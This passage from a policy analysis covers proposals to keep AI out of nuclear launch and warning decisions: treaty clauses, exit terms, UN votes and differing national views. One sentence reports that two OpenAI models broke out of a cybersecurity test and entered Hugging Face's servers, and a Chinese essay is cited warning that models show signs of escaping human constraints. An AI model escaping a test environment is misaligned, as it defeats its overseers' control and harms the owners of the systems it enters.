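Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gave the assembly a more detailed programme. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he called the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, and "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, which are automated barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. For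 example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also keep AI-assisted software out of choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war.

Kimball does not discuss the drawbacks of a firebreak. It would add another safeguard to a system built to the "always/never" requirement, and military planners will want to know how often it would block a genuine order.

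Kimball wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems. His September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds independent audits. He is more flexible about legal form than the Rome signatories, writing that the commitment to human control could come through coordinated action or "ideally a binding agreement".

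The third statement came from the 75 governments that are party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021 and forbids them to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. Their first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use*, they warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

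The AI passage is a request and creates no new legal duty. The parties have no nuclear weapons, so they have no nuclear command systems of their own in which AI could be used. The same document also rejects the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, as Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports. A nuclear-armed state that fully agreed with the AI passage therefore still couldn't endorse the whole text without rejecting its own defence policy.

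### What a treaty adds to talk

A government can easily promise restraint in a dialogue, but making the same promise in a treaty is harder because the treaty must be ratified. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and many countries also have to change their own laws. A government that planned to cheat could still ratify, but it would have to use its political influence to pass a rule it meant to break, and some of its own officials and legislators would then have reason to defend the rule.

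A treaty also stays in force when governments change. Kimball reports that diplomatic work on the 2023 American political declaration on military AI stalled under the second Trump administration. A treaty would have bound the United States until it formally withdrew. The difference is real but smaller than supporters sometimes suggest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how earlier agreements ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. A new president can withdraw from a treaty, but only in public and usually after a notice period in which the other parties can respond.

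The third benefit of a treaty is a public standard for breaches, because other governments can cite the article that a country has broken. The Paris Agreement shows that such a standard is useful but limited. Countries had to submit new emission targets by February 2025, and only 57 of 194 had done so by September. Anyone could see which countries were late, but the embarrassment didn't make most governments submit on time.

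Some treaty breaches cannot be detected without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a clear prohibition but no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for years after joining. A treaty can create and fund a system for detecting cheating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other parties not to acquire such weapons, relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear ban treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires its parties to designate an authority to verify the end of nuclear weapons programmes. Finke thinks governments accepted nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Inspecting software is technically harder, and inspecting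 AI would require methods that may not exist yet.

Supporters also expect treaties to create a stigma that affects states that have not joined. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) grades 197 states against the ban treaty. It rates parties and signatories as compliant or non-compliant, and all other states as "compatible" or "non-compatible". Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said the December conference had already influenced nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for victims of its own tests. This is weak evidence because both steps concern past tests rather than arsenals or command systems, and the timing alone cannot show that the conference caused them.

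Land mines are a better test of whether stigma restrains states outside a treaty. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but in 2014 it announced that it would stop using them outside the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration loosened that policy in 2020. In 2025 five European member states near Russia gave notice that they would leave the treaty. So stigma can affect outsiders for a time, but it weakens when states feel threatened, as they would in a crisis between nuclear powers. Stigma also depends on visible evidence, such as photographs of mine victims, and the public can't see a planning program at work in a bunker.

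### Rules that could keep pace

Treaty drafters have remedies for outdated definitions, slow negotiation and slow amendments. The sample clauses below show how those remedies might look in a treaty on AI in nuclear command.

The usual answer to ageing definitions is to ban a function and leave the technology out of the text.

> No Party shall deploy a system that can initiate an order to use a nuclear weapon. Only a person authorised by national law may initiate such an order.

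The clause doesn't depend on how a system works, so it covers a simple rule-based program from the 1980s, a language model and whatever replaces language models. The choice of verb matters because "transmit" would have outlawed the software that composes and sends a coded message after the president has decided, while "initiate" allows it.

It also does not cover the steps before the decision. A president who picks the first option on a list written by an algorithm has initiated the order personally, and the state has complied. To reach the earlier steps, drafters need more functional rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) contains several. It came out of three years of meetings among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5). The framework would keep launch command on a network with no link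 to warning or decision support. It calls for a second source of information for comparison wherever probabilistic AI detects threats. States would also promise not to corrupt the data in each other's nuclear command systems.

These rules would last because they describe connections and acts. Kimball's proposal on targeting could become outdated more easily. It forbids "AI-assisted" software, so governments would have to agree on which of today's planning programs count as AI. If drafters removed that term and banned any software that proposes targets, the ban would cover programs that command centres have used for years. Bans on functions work best where no state wants to automate those functions.

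When negotiation is slow, states should agree on a little now and schedule talks on the rest. Diplomats call the first text a framework convention and the later ones protocols.

> Article 1 binds the Parties from the day this Convention enters into force. Within one year they shall open negotiations on protocols for missile warning, threat assessment and decision support. A protocol binds the Parties that accept it.

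The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and cooperation. Limits on harmful chemicals came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would include restrictions from the start. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time for a first stage without restrictions, but AI moves too fast for that. The same reasoning applies to nuclear command, so the sample puts the launch rule in the first text.

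States that have won praise for agreeing to a framework convention, the easy part, may lose interest and never negotiate its protocols. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under a framework convention from 1980, have not yet produced a protocol after more than ten years.

For slow amendments, the remedy is a technical annex with a lighter procedure.

> Annex A lists the tests that warning software must pass before a Party connects it to nuclear command. A change to Annex A takes effect 180 days after the secretariat circulates it, for every Party that has not objected within 90 days.

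A party that does not object is taken to consent here, so a parliament cannot hold up a change by failing to act. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a two-thirds majority, if consensus fails, tighten the limits on chemicals already under control. The decision binds all parties, normally six months later. Nuclear-armed states would almost certainly refuse to let a majority set rules for their command systems, so the sample lets each party opt out of a change. As a result, rivals may be applying different tests after a few rounds of changes.

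None of this helps if nobody notices that a rule has become obsolete, so treaties also schedule reviews.

> The Parties shall meet every two years. Before each meeting, each Party shall repeat its fail-safe review and report which functions in its nuclear command use software that learns from data. If a meeting ends without agreement, all existing obligations continue.

The European Leadership Network suggests repeating the review. A single check provides little information about a system that the military will update the following year. The clause does name a technology, "software that learns from data", but a loose definition does less harm in a duty to report than in a ban, because a government that reports too much just does some unnecessary paperwork.

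The last sentence matters because reviews often fail. In 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, but the NPT stayed in force, as this treaty would.

### Exit and expiry

Drafters also have to decide how a state may leave and whether the treaty should end on a set date. Finke's survey found that these terms vary widely.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
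|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | No party has left |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | Ran its term; New START followed |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in February 2026 |
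| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States withdrew twice |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | No party has left |

Many of these treaties let a state withdraw only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself judges whether they have. Other parties may dispute a withdrawal, and many still don't recognise the one North Korea announced from the NPT in 2003.

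Even if a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave if all the parties consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. That argument would be hard to make about an AI treaty, because all its parties would expect the technology to change.

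Finke's own proposal is an agreement to cap the computing power that developers may use to train the most advanced models. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions under which governments could safely raise the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

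Only part of this applies to nuclear command. Finke needs conditions for relaxing the cap because computing power is only a proxy for danger, and because the cap deprives the world of useful technology. A ban on machines that initiate launch orders forbids the dangerous act itself, and no state gives up much by obeying it, so there is no reason for it to expire. Rules on warning software are closer to Finke's case. Better software could prevent false alarms, and a strict rule written in 2027 might block it in 2032. An expiry date makes sense for these rules, as long as governments remember Finke's point that developers who expect a limit to lapse will prepare for that day. A military could build and test a forbidden system in advance and switch it on as soon as the rule expires.

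Finke's four-month figure does not apply here. Finke based it on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that the parties would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. A military that already has the software can connect it in far less time. A better basis would be the time rivals need to adjust their warning procedures and retrain crews, which suggests a longer period.

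> This Treaty has unlimited duration. Each annex lapses after five years unless the Parties renew it. A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, stating the extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests. If it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

The wartime rule comes from the nuclear ban treaty. It would apply when human control matters most, which is also why a nuclear-armed state would probably strike it out. Without it, a government could give notice of withdrawal during a crisis, and its rival might see that as preparation for an attack.

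Finke also assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed. That leaves out Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Finke can treat these states as followers in a race for computing power, but they already have nuclear weapons. In both settings, though, the main penalty for cheating is damage to a state's reputation.

### A treaty without the nuclear-armed states

A limit on AI in nuclear command can restrain only the nine states that have nuclear weapons, and none of them belongs to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Many of their allies stay away too. According to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, Japan and the NATO members did not even send observers to the December conference. On this view, the 75 governments that have joined the treaty never had nuclear weapons to give up.

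All of the P5 belong to the NPT, but treaty supporters can take little encouragement from it. The first draft of the outcome document for its 2026 review conference referred to human control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations record of the conference shows that a later draft left this out. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. If the P5 can't agree to a sentence in a non-binding document, they seem unlikely to agree to a treaty.

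Supporters reply that a treaty on launch authority would commit the P5 to a principle they already accept, human control over nuclear use. Kimball collected their statements. Russia told the 2026 conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces and called this approach "an immutable constant". The United States told the conference that a person would stay in the loop in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022, and China's president affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024.

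This reply is only partly convincing. A state that intends to keep its word should lose little by putting it in writing, so the refusal in 2026 needs an explanation. Russia may have been withholding support for the text because of other disputes, which is what Rand feared would happen if existing nuclear forums took up AI. Or these governments may want to remain free to define human control for themselves. The first obstacle could disappear when relations improve, but the second would remain.

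Supporters can also cite the NPT, which France and China joined only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, as evidence that a treaty can start without some important states and bring them in later. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were in from the start, and the NPT recognised the P5 as nuclear-weapon states. The ban treaty offers nothing comparable, since a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to disarm. The precedent fits much better with a narrow agreement on launch authority that two or three nuclear powers could start and others could join. The Future of Life Institute's framework follows roughly that path, beginning with a joint P5 declaration, then extending to all nuclear-armed states and eventually to a global instrument.

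Countries without nuclear weapons have some leverage. One of the American warning radars is in Greenland, part of the Danish realm, and the ban treaty forbids its parties to help anyone do what it prohibits. A host country that joined the treaty could try to set conditions on the software at such a site. For now this leverage is mostly theoretical, because Denmark is in NATO and outside the ban treaty, and the leading AI companies are in nuclear-armed states.

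The objection therefore holds against the ban treaty as a direct restraint on AI in nuclear command, but it doesn't rule out a treaty that the nuclear-armed states negotiate themselves. Kimball accepts that they won't reach one without "sustained, serious dialogue". He complained in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. Even if such talks began, the rule these states could accept most easily would be the one on launch authority, because none of the P5 says it wants a machine to make that decision.

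## The case for national rules without new international limits

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

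Several of these governments, and some analysts, think national rules are enough. They argue that a nuclear power already has every reason to keep control of its own weapons and that existing law covers AI as it covers any other tool. They also expect that new international limits would be impossible to verify or would deprive them of an advantage. People who hold this view may still favour informal talks.

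### Why four nuclear powers voted no

The resolution is not binding. Mexico, its sponsor, said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the resolution set up no new process and cost nothing. Fear of inspections therefore cannot explain the votes against it.

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three governments on 31 October, the United States, Britain and France complained only that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated an earlier pledge to keep humans in control. That complaint is a weak reason for voting no, because Australia, Switzerland and Japan also wanted more about the benefits, yet Australia and Switzerland supported the resolution and Japan abstained. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition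 in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

Russia considered the resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. It also objected to discussing AI in nuclear command separately from the wider strategic balance, and said such sensitive discussions should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Its concern about definitions is reasonable, but the lack of shared definitions is also one of the main arguments for holding talks.

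American opposition extends beyond this resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need careful management.

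Trump was speaking about AI in general, and his administration does exchange assurances on military uses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and President Xi had an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. No written statement from their talks mentioned it.

### Pledges and statutes

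In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. Two months later, in a paper for that year's NPT review conference, Britain, the United States and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration repeated this in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026. Supporters of national rules can fairly cite this continuity between presidents against Kimball's complaint that such policies are changeable.

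The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements from the P5, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. It describes a broad but loose consensus on keeping a human in the loop, with no agreed constraints on AI tools. As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to implement or enforce that principle.

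The United States has also put part of its position into law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle is narrower than the 2022 pledge, which also covers actions that inform the decision, such as warning and advice. The section does not set a test for the military to pass or a penalty for failing it.

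A stronger rule was still a draft in mid-November 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. Much of its language on AI came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would also make it policy to maximize military autonomy and AI. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain.

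A statute would matter because the executive can change its own rules quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that such systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

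"Any lawful use" also leaves the limits to existing law. The law of armed conflict restricts attacks, including those planned by software, but it does not limit how often a missile-warning program may be wrong or set a minimum time for a president to question a warning.

### Lin's five principles

The governments' statements say little about why national limits should work better than international ones. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the reasoning in detail. Lin is a specialist in security and technology at Stanford, and the article appeared in the Texas National Security Review. He offers policymakers five principles:

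1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command.
2. Nobody can judge AI's risks apart from a country's forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI that threatens one another's nuclear forces.
4. States can reduce the risks that come from their own AI.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

Lin thinks the existing pledges are useful but do not go far enough. He imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. A human is technically in the loop but has no other information to base a decision on. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", even if they lack a firm definition, because they direct attention to what people should do.

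The second principle relates to launch on warning. A country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to adopt that policy, so a false alarm there would be less dangerous, whatever software produced it. Lin takes no position on whether to eliminate such missiles.

His case against international limits concerns verification. Cold War treaties covered objects that the other side could generally see, such as silos, submarines and missile tests. AI work happens indoors and mostly serves civilian purposes, so satellites reveal nothing about it. Inspectors on site would do little better, because they cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Each party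 would also give up useful capabilities, some of them civilian, without being able to confirm that the others had done the same.

This argument works best for the danger Lin starts from, AI that makes a disarming first strike easier, such as software that finds submarines. It is harder to justify applying it to every limit. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. If so, a state would gain little by breaking a ban on it, and the ban could hold even if verification were weak. The ban would change little at first, and its value would be in stopping governments from changing their minds later.

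### Limits that a state sets for itself

A government can manage the risks of its own software without inspecting a rival. Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He does not combine them into a score, but the more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is. He treats software that predicts when parts will fail as fairly safe, while missile-warning software does much worse on the same conditions.

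| Condition for lower risk | Predicting part failures | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No |
| Companies pursue something similar | Yes | Partly; they build image recognition but do not look for attacks |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most |
| Developers can test it against known answers | Yes | For single missile launches, but not for a large nuclear attack |
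| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if older software and trained crews remain |
| Safeguards can contain a failure | Yes | Only until a launch order goes out |

By this test, a cautious state would bring AI into warning systems late and slowly. Yet the American military is already close to using machine learning in them, and it has not published a comparable test that would let outsiders judge the decision. Lin's conditions describe what self-restraint could look like, but they are not evidence that any government practises it.

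The example under his fifth principle is more reassuring. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm someone's identity at a secure site, for example by recognizing how they walk.

### What a rival cannot see

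Lin uses an American false alarm from November 1979 to show how a state's own AI could mislead it. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so the error was apparent only to somebody who looked beyond those data. Lin thinks an AI combining the data would almost certainly have judged the attack real.

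If the United States had acted on that alarm, the first victims would have been Soviet. This is the main weakness in the claim that each nuclear power already has every reason to be careful. A warning system that misses fewer real attacks will usually raise more false alarms, and its owner chooses the balance between the two. The owner benefits from earlier warning, but the rival shares the danger of a false alarm and has no say in that choice.

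Defenders can answer that retaliation would destroy the owner too, so self-interest already gives a government reason to prevent the worst case. This argument is persuasive for a government that trusts its forces to survive a first strike. But a government that fears losing its weapons within minutes may accept more false alarms to preserve its ability to retaliate, and its rival cannot change that by writing careful rules for its own software.

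National restraint also does little to reassure a rival who cannot observe it. In the game described earlier, a state that planned to integrate AI would still promise not to. Governments make the same criticism of voluntary halts in producing material for nuclear weapons. America, Britain and France have stopped production, and in their joint explanation of vote they urged a nuclear-weapon state that had not declared a halt, evidently China, to do the same. India's delegate told the committee that these halts are "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", and that a treaty would be binding, irreversible and verifiable.

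In the same speech, however, India said it was continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Outsiders can notice a breach of a test halt more easily than a breach of limits on AI in nuclear command. A global network of monitoring stations can detect nuclear explosions, but no such network can detect new software in a command bunker.

### Restraint that others can match

Supporters of national rules reply that states can publish what they will not do and invite others to match it, without negotiating a text. The United States tried this with human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that at a May 2024 briefing, State Department official Paul Dean said Washington would welcome the same statement from China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian statements that Kimball collected both came later, and India told the Conference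 on Disarmament in February 2026 that such decisions would remain under human control.

This is a respectable record for two years without a treaty, but it does not show that the American pledge caused the others, which required little of the countries that made them. Xi's statement also came from a meeting with President Biden, so it supports the case for dialogue at least as well as the case for national rules.

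States have matched each other's more demanding steps without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later. The two governments removed thousands of weapons from service far faster than a treaty would have allowed. But they did not agree to any inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed the promised steps.

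The precedent suggests that unilateral steps work better when a rival can see the change. Removing vulnerable missiles from silos would be visible from space and would also reduce the owner's need to launch on warning. An American statute banning AI launch decisions would be less visible. Chinese and Russian officials could read it and would know that a president could not lawfully drop it without Congress, but they could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed it.

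How much can be left to national rules depends on several facts that supporters of talks, treaties and national rules dispute. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing mean different things by "AI risk", matching pledges may hide a disagreement that only talks would uncover, and a treaty would need definitions that do not yet exist. All three camps also rely on human control. If a person at the end of an automated chain adds little protection, so does a promise to keep one there, whether a government makes it alone or in a treaty. Lin's objection would be much weaker if inspectors could check even part of what a military's software does. The choice also depends on whether past talks or treaties changed what rival armed forces did when their governments distrusted each other.

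## How national understandings of AI risk differ

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but with different dangers in mind. They also disagree about what a person must control and which machines count as autonomous weapons.

Two studies compare how nuclear-armed states view AI risk. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), written for the European Leadership Network, covers the P5. Experts reviewed the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and specialists from all five countries then met at a workshop. Su and colleagues extended the comparison to the other nuclear-armed states in 2025. Much of the evidence is unofficial. For Russia, Saltini's overview of the uses each country sees for AI in nuclear command relies entirely on outside experts. The table combines the two studies with later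 statements.

| | Danger named first | What human control means | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Published on AI in nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A rival's lead, then accident | A person in the loop for nuclear decisions; "appropriate" judgement over other weapons | One that selects and attacks targets unaided, even if a person can override it | The most of any state: policy reviews, a statute, commanders' speeches |
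| China | A rival's superiority and a disarming strike; lately also loss of control | People decide on nuclear use; no official word on earlier steps | Calls a weapon "unacceptable" only if it has five traits at once | Almost nothing official |
| Russia | Falling behind, and losing its command system in an attack | People decide on nuclear use; rejects talk of "meaningful" control | A fully autonomous machine that works without any operator | Occasional remarks by commanders |
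| Britain | Unsafe or unethical use by adversaries | Political control of nuclear weapons; otherwise it depends on context | No official definition | A pledge, and word that risk research is under way |
| France | Other nuclear powers relying too much on AI | An unbroken human chain of command and responsibility | Rejects fully autonomous weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones | A pledge and little else |
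| India | Escalation, according to retired officers | A political council authorizes nuclear use | No settled definition | Its command structure, and a 2026 statement on human control |
| Pakistan | India's missile defences and fast strikes | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | One without human control; wants binding limits | Little beyond endorsing that principle |
| Non-nuclear majority | Accident and rapid escalation | People control the selection and attack of targets | One that performs those two functions alone | Nothing to publish; asks the nuclear powers to do so |

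### Which danger comes first

American leaders mostly worry about losing a race. In September 2026, President Trump said he was not concerned about the pace of AI progress, only about what would happen if the United States did not win (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s going to be fine’*, 2026). An industry source told the newspaper that most officials in his administration want to go faster, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those most concerned about an unchecked leap in AI capability. In the nuclear field, Saltini found that American officials drew attention to accidental launches and escalation.

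Chinese officials and scholars have long worried about American superiority. At a UN weapons conference in 2021, China's arms control envoy, Li Song, opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The underlying fear is about China's ability to retaliate. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing that described growing fear in China and Russia of American technology for finding mobile missile launchers. Saltini writes that China wants nuclear powers to refrain from using AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic forces.

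In 2026, loss of control also became a prominent theme in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic had described. That month, China published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of control as a danger.

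On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. The article states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version that kept this warning but left out the proposed remedies.

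The essay never mentions nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence about nuclear policy than the warning suggests. A Chinese official could agree with all of it and still refuse to discuss China's missile-warning software. Qing Yuan wrote that low trust between the great powers makes cooperation on military AI difficult, and he partly blamed export controls and exclusive clubs, evidently meaning American policy. He recommended starting with less sensitive work such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, while states hold long-term talks on limiting autonomous weapons.

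Chinese writers also cite loss of control to criticize the United States. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website presented this as what can happen when a government leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Americans may take such a warning as propaganda, even if its author is sincere.

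The Chinese military wants some of the capabilities the essay warns about. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and act faster than its adversaries. Qing Yuan listed command systems that shorten decision time among the dangers, because an algorithm's misjudgement could make a conflict escalate quickly. These positions are compatible, because a government can fear what would happen if every military used AI to make decisions faster and still not want its own to be the slowest.

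Russian analysts see investment in military AI as necessary to keep up with richer rivals. Saltini also found strong concern in Russia about keeping nuclear command working after an attack. Russian doctrine treats an attack on that system as possible grounds for nuclear use. The war in Ukraine has made this fear more concrete. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and its drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and aircraft, as well as strategic bombers.

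British and French officials worry more about how other countries will use AI. Britain's defence ministry expects adversaries to use it in ways Britain would consider unsafe and unethical, and has written of "machine-speed escalation". French officials worry mainly that other nuclear powers might rely on AI too heavily. France publishes little about AI in its own nuclear forces. Saltini attributes this to French specialists' view that the technology is too immature, and to a national debate on deterrence so conservative that raising AI can look like a departure from settled policy.

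Indian official documents mostly avoid the subject, though retired officers have written about escalation and called for human oversight. Pakistan's concerns are about India, and it has developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that incorporate AI. According to RSIS, Pakistan abstained on the 2025 UN resolution partly because the resolution covered only AI inside nuclear command and left out other ways AI could raise nuclear danger.

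Most countries without nuclear weapons treat accidents as the main risk from AI. Austria and several partners warned in 2023 of "error and fast-tracked escalation", and another group of states listed design flaws, biased data and misuse. These countries have no nuclear arsenal to lose in a disarming strike, but fallout from a mistaken launch could reach them.

Fear of a disarming strike is common among the nuclear powers, even where leaders cite another concern first. In May 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that AI and better sensors might expose America's missile submarines, and recommended truck-mounted missiles as insurance. A British House of Lords committee reached a similar view of the threat to retaliatory forces. American and Chinese specialists therefore fear much the same technology when the other side has it, but this is a poor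 basis for agreement because each country wants that technology for itself.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is unusually narrow. In a working paper for UN talks, China (2022) listed five basic characteristics:

1. It carries a lethal payload.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
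4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads these five criteria as cumulative, so a weapon is banned only if it meets all of them. Any other weapon can stay in use as long as humans are involved to an "appropriate" degree. An army could therefore avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon that meets all five criteria anyway, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

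The same weapon can count as autonomous under one country's definition but not under another's. Suppose a drone searches an area, picks a vehicle and destroys it, while an operator watches on a screen and can call it back. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would class the drone as autonomous because it selects and attacks targets without further action by the operator. It does not meet China's criteria, because the operator can stop it. It probably falls outside Russia's definition too, since an operator is involved. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many non-nuclear states want people to keep significant control over the selection and attack of targets. They would ask whether watching a screen gives the operator that control.

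States have also proposed rival definitions in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, includes separate papers from China, from Russia and from seven European states, including France. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, which China's *Working paper* (2025) called a crucial platform for the subject. These definitions were not written for nuclear command and fit it badly. A missile-warning program carries no explosive and attacks nothing, so a state could obey the strictest ban on autonomous weapons and still fully automate its warning system.

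### What counts as human control

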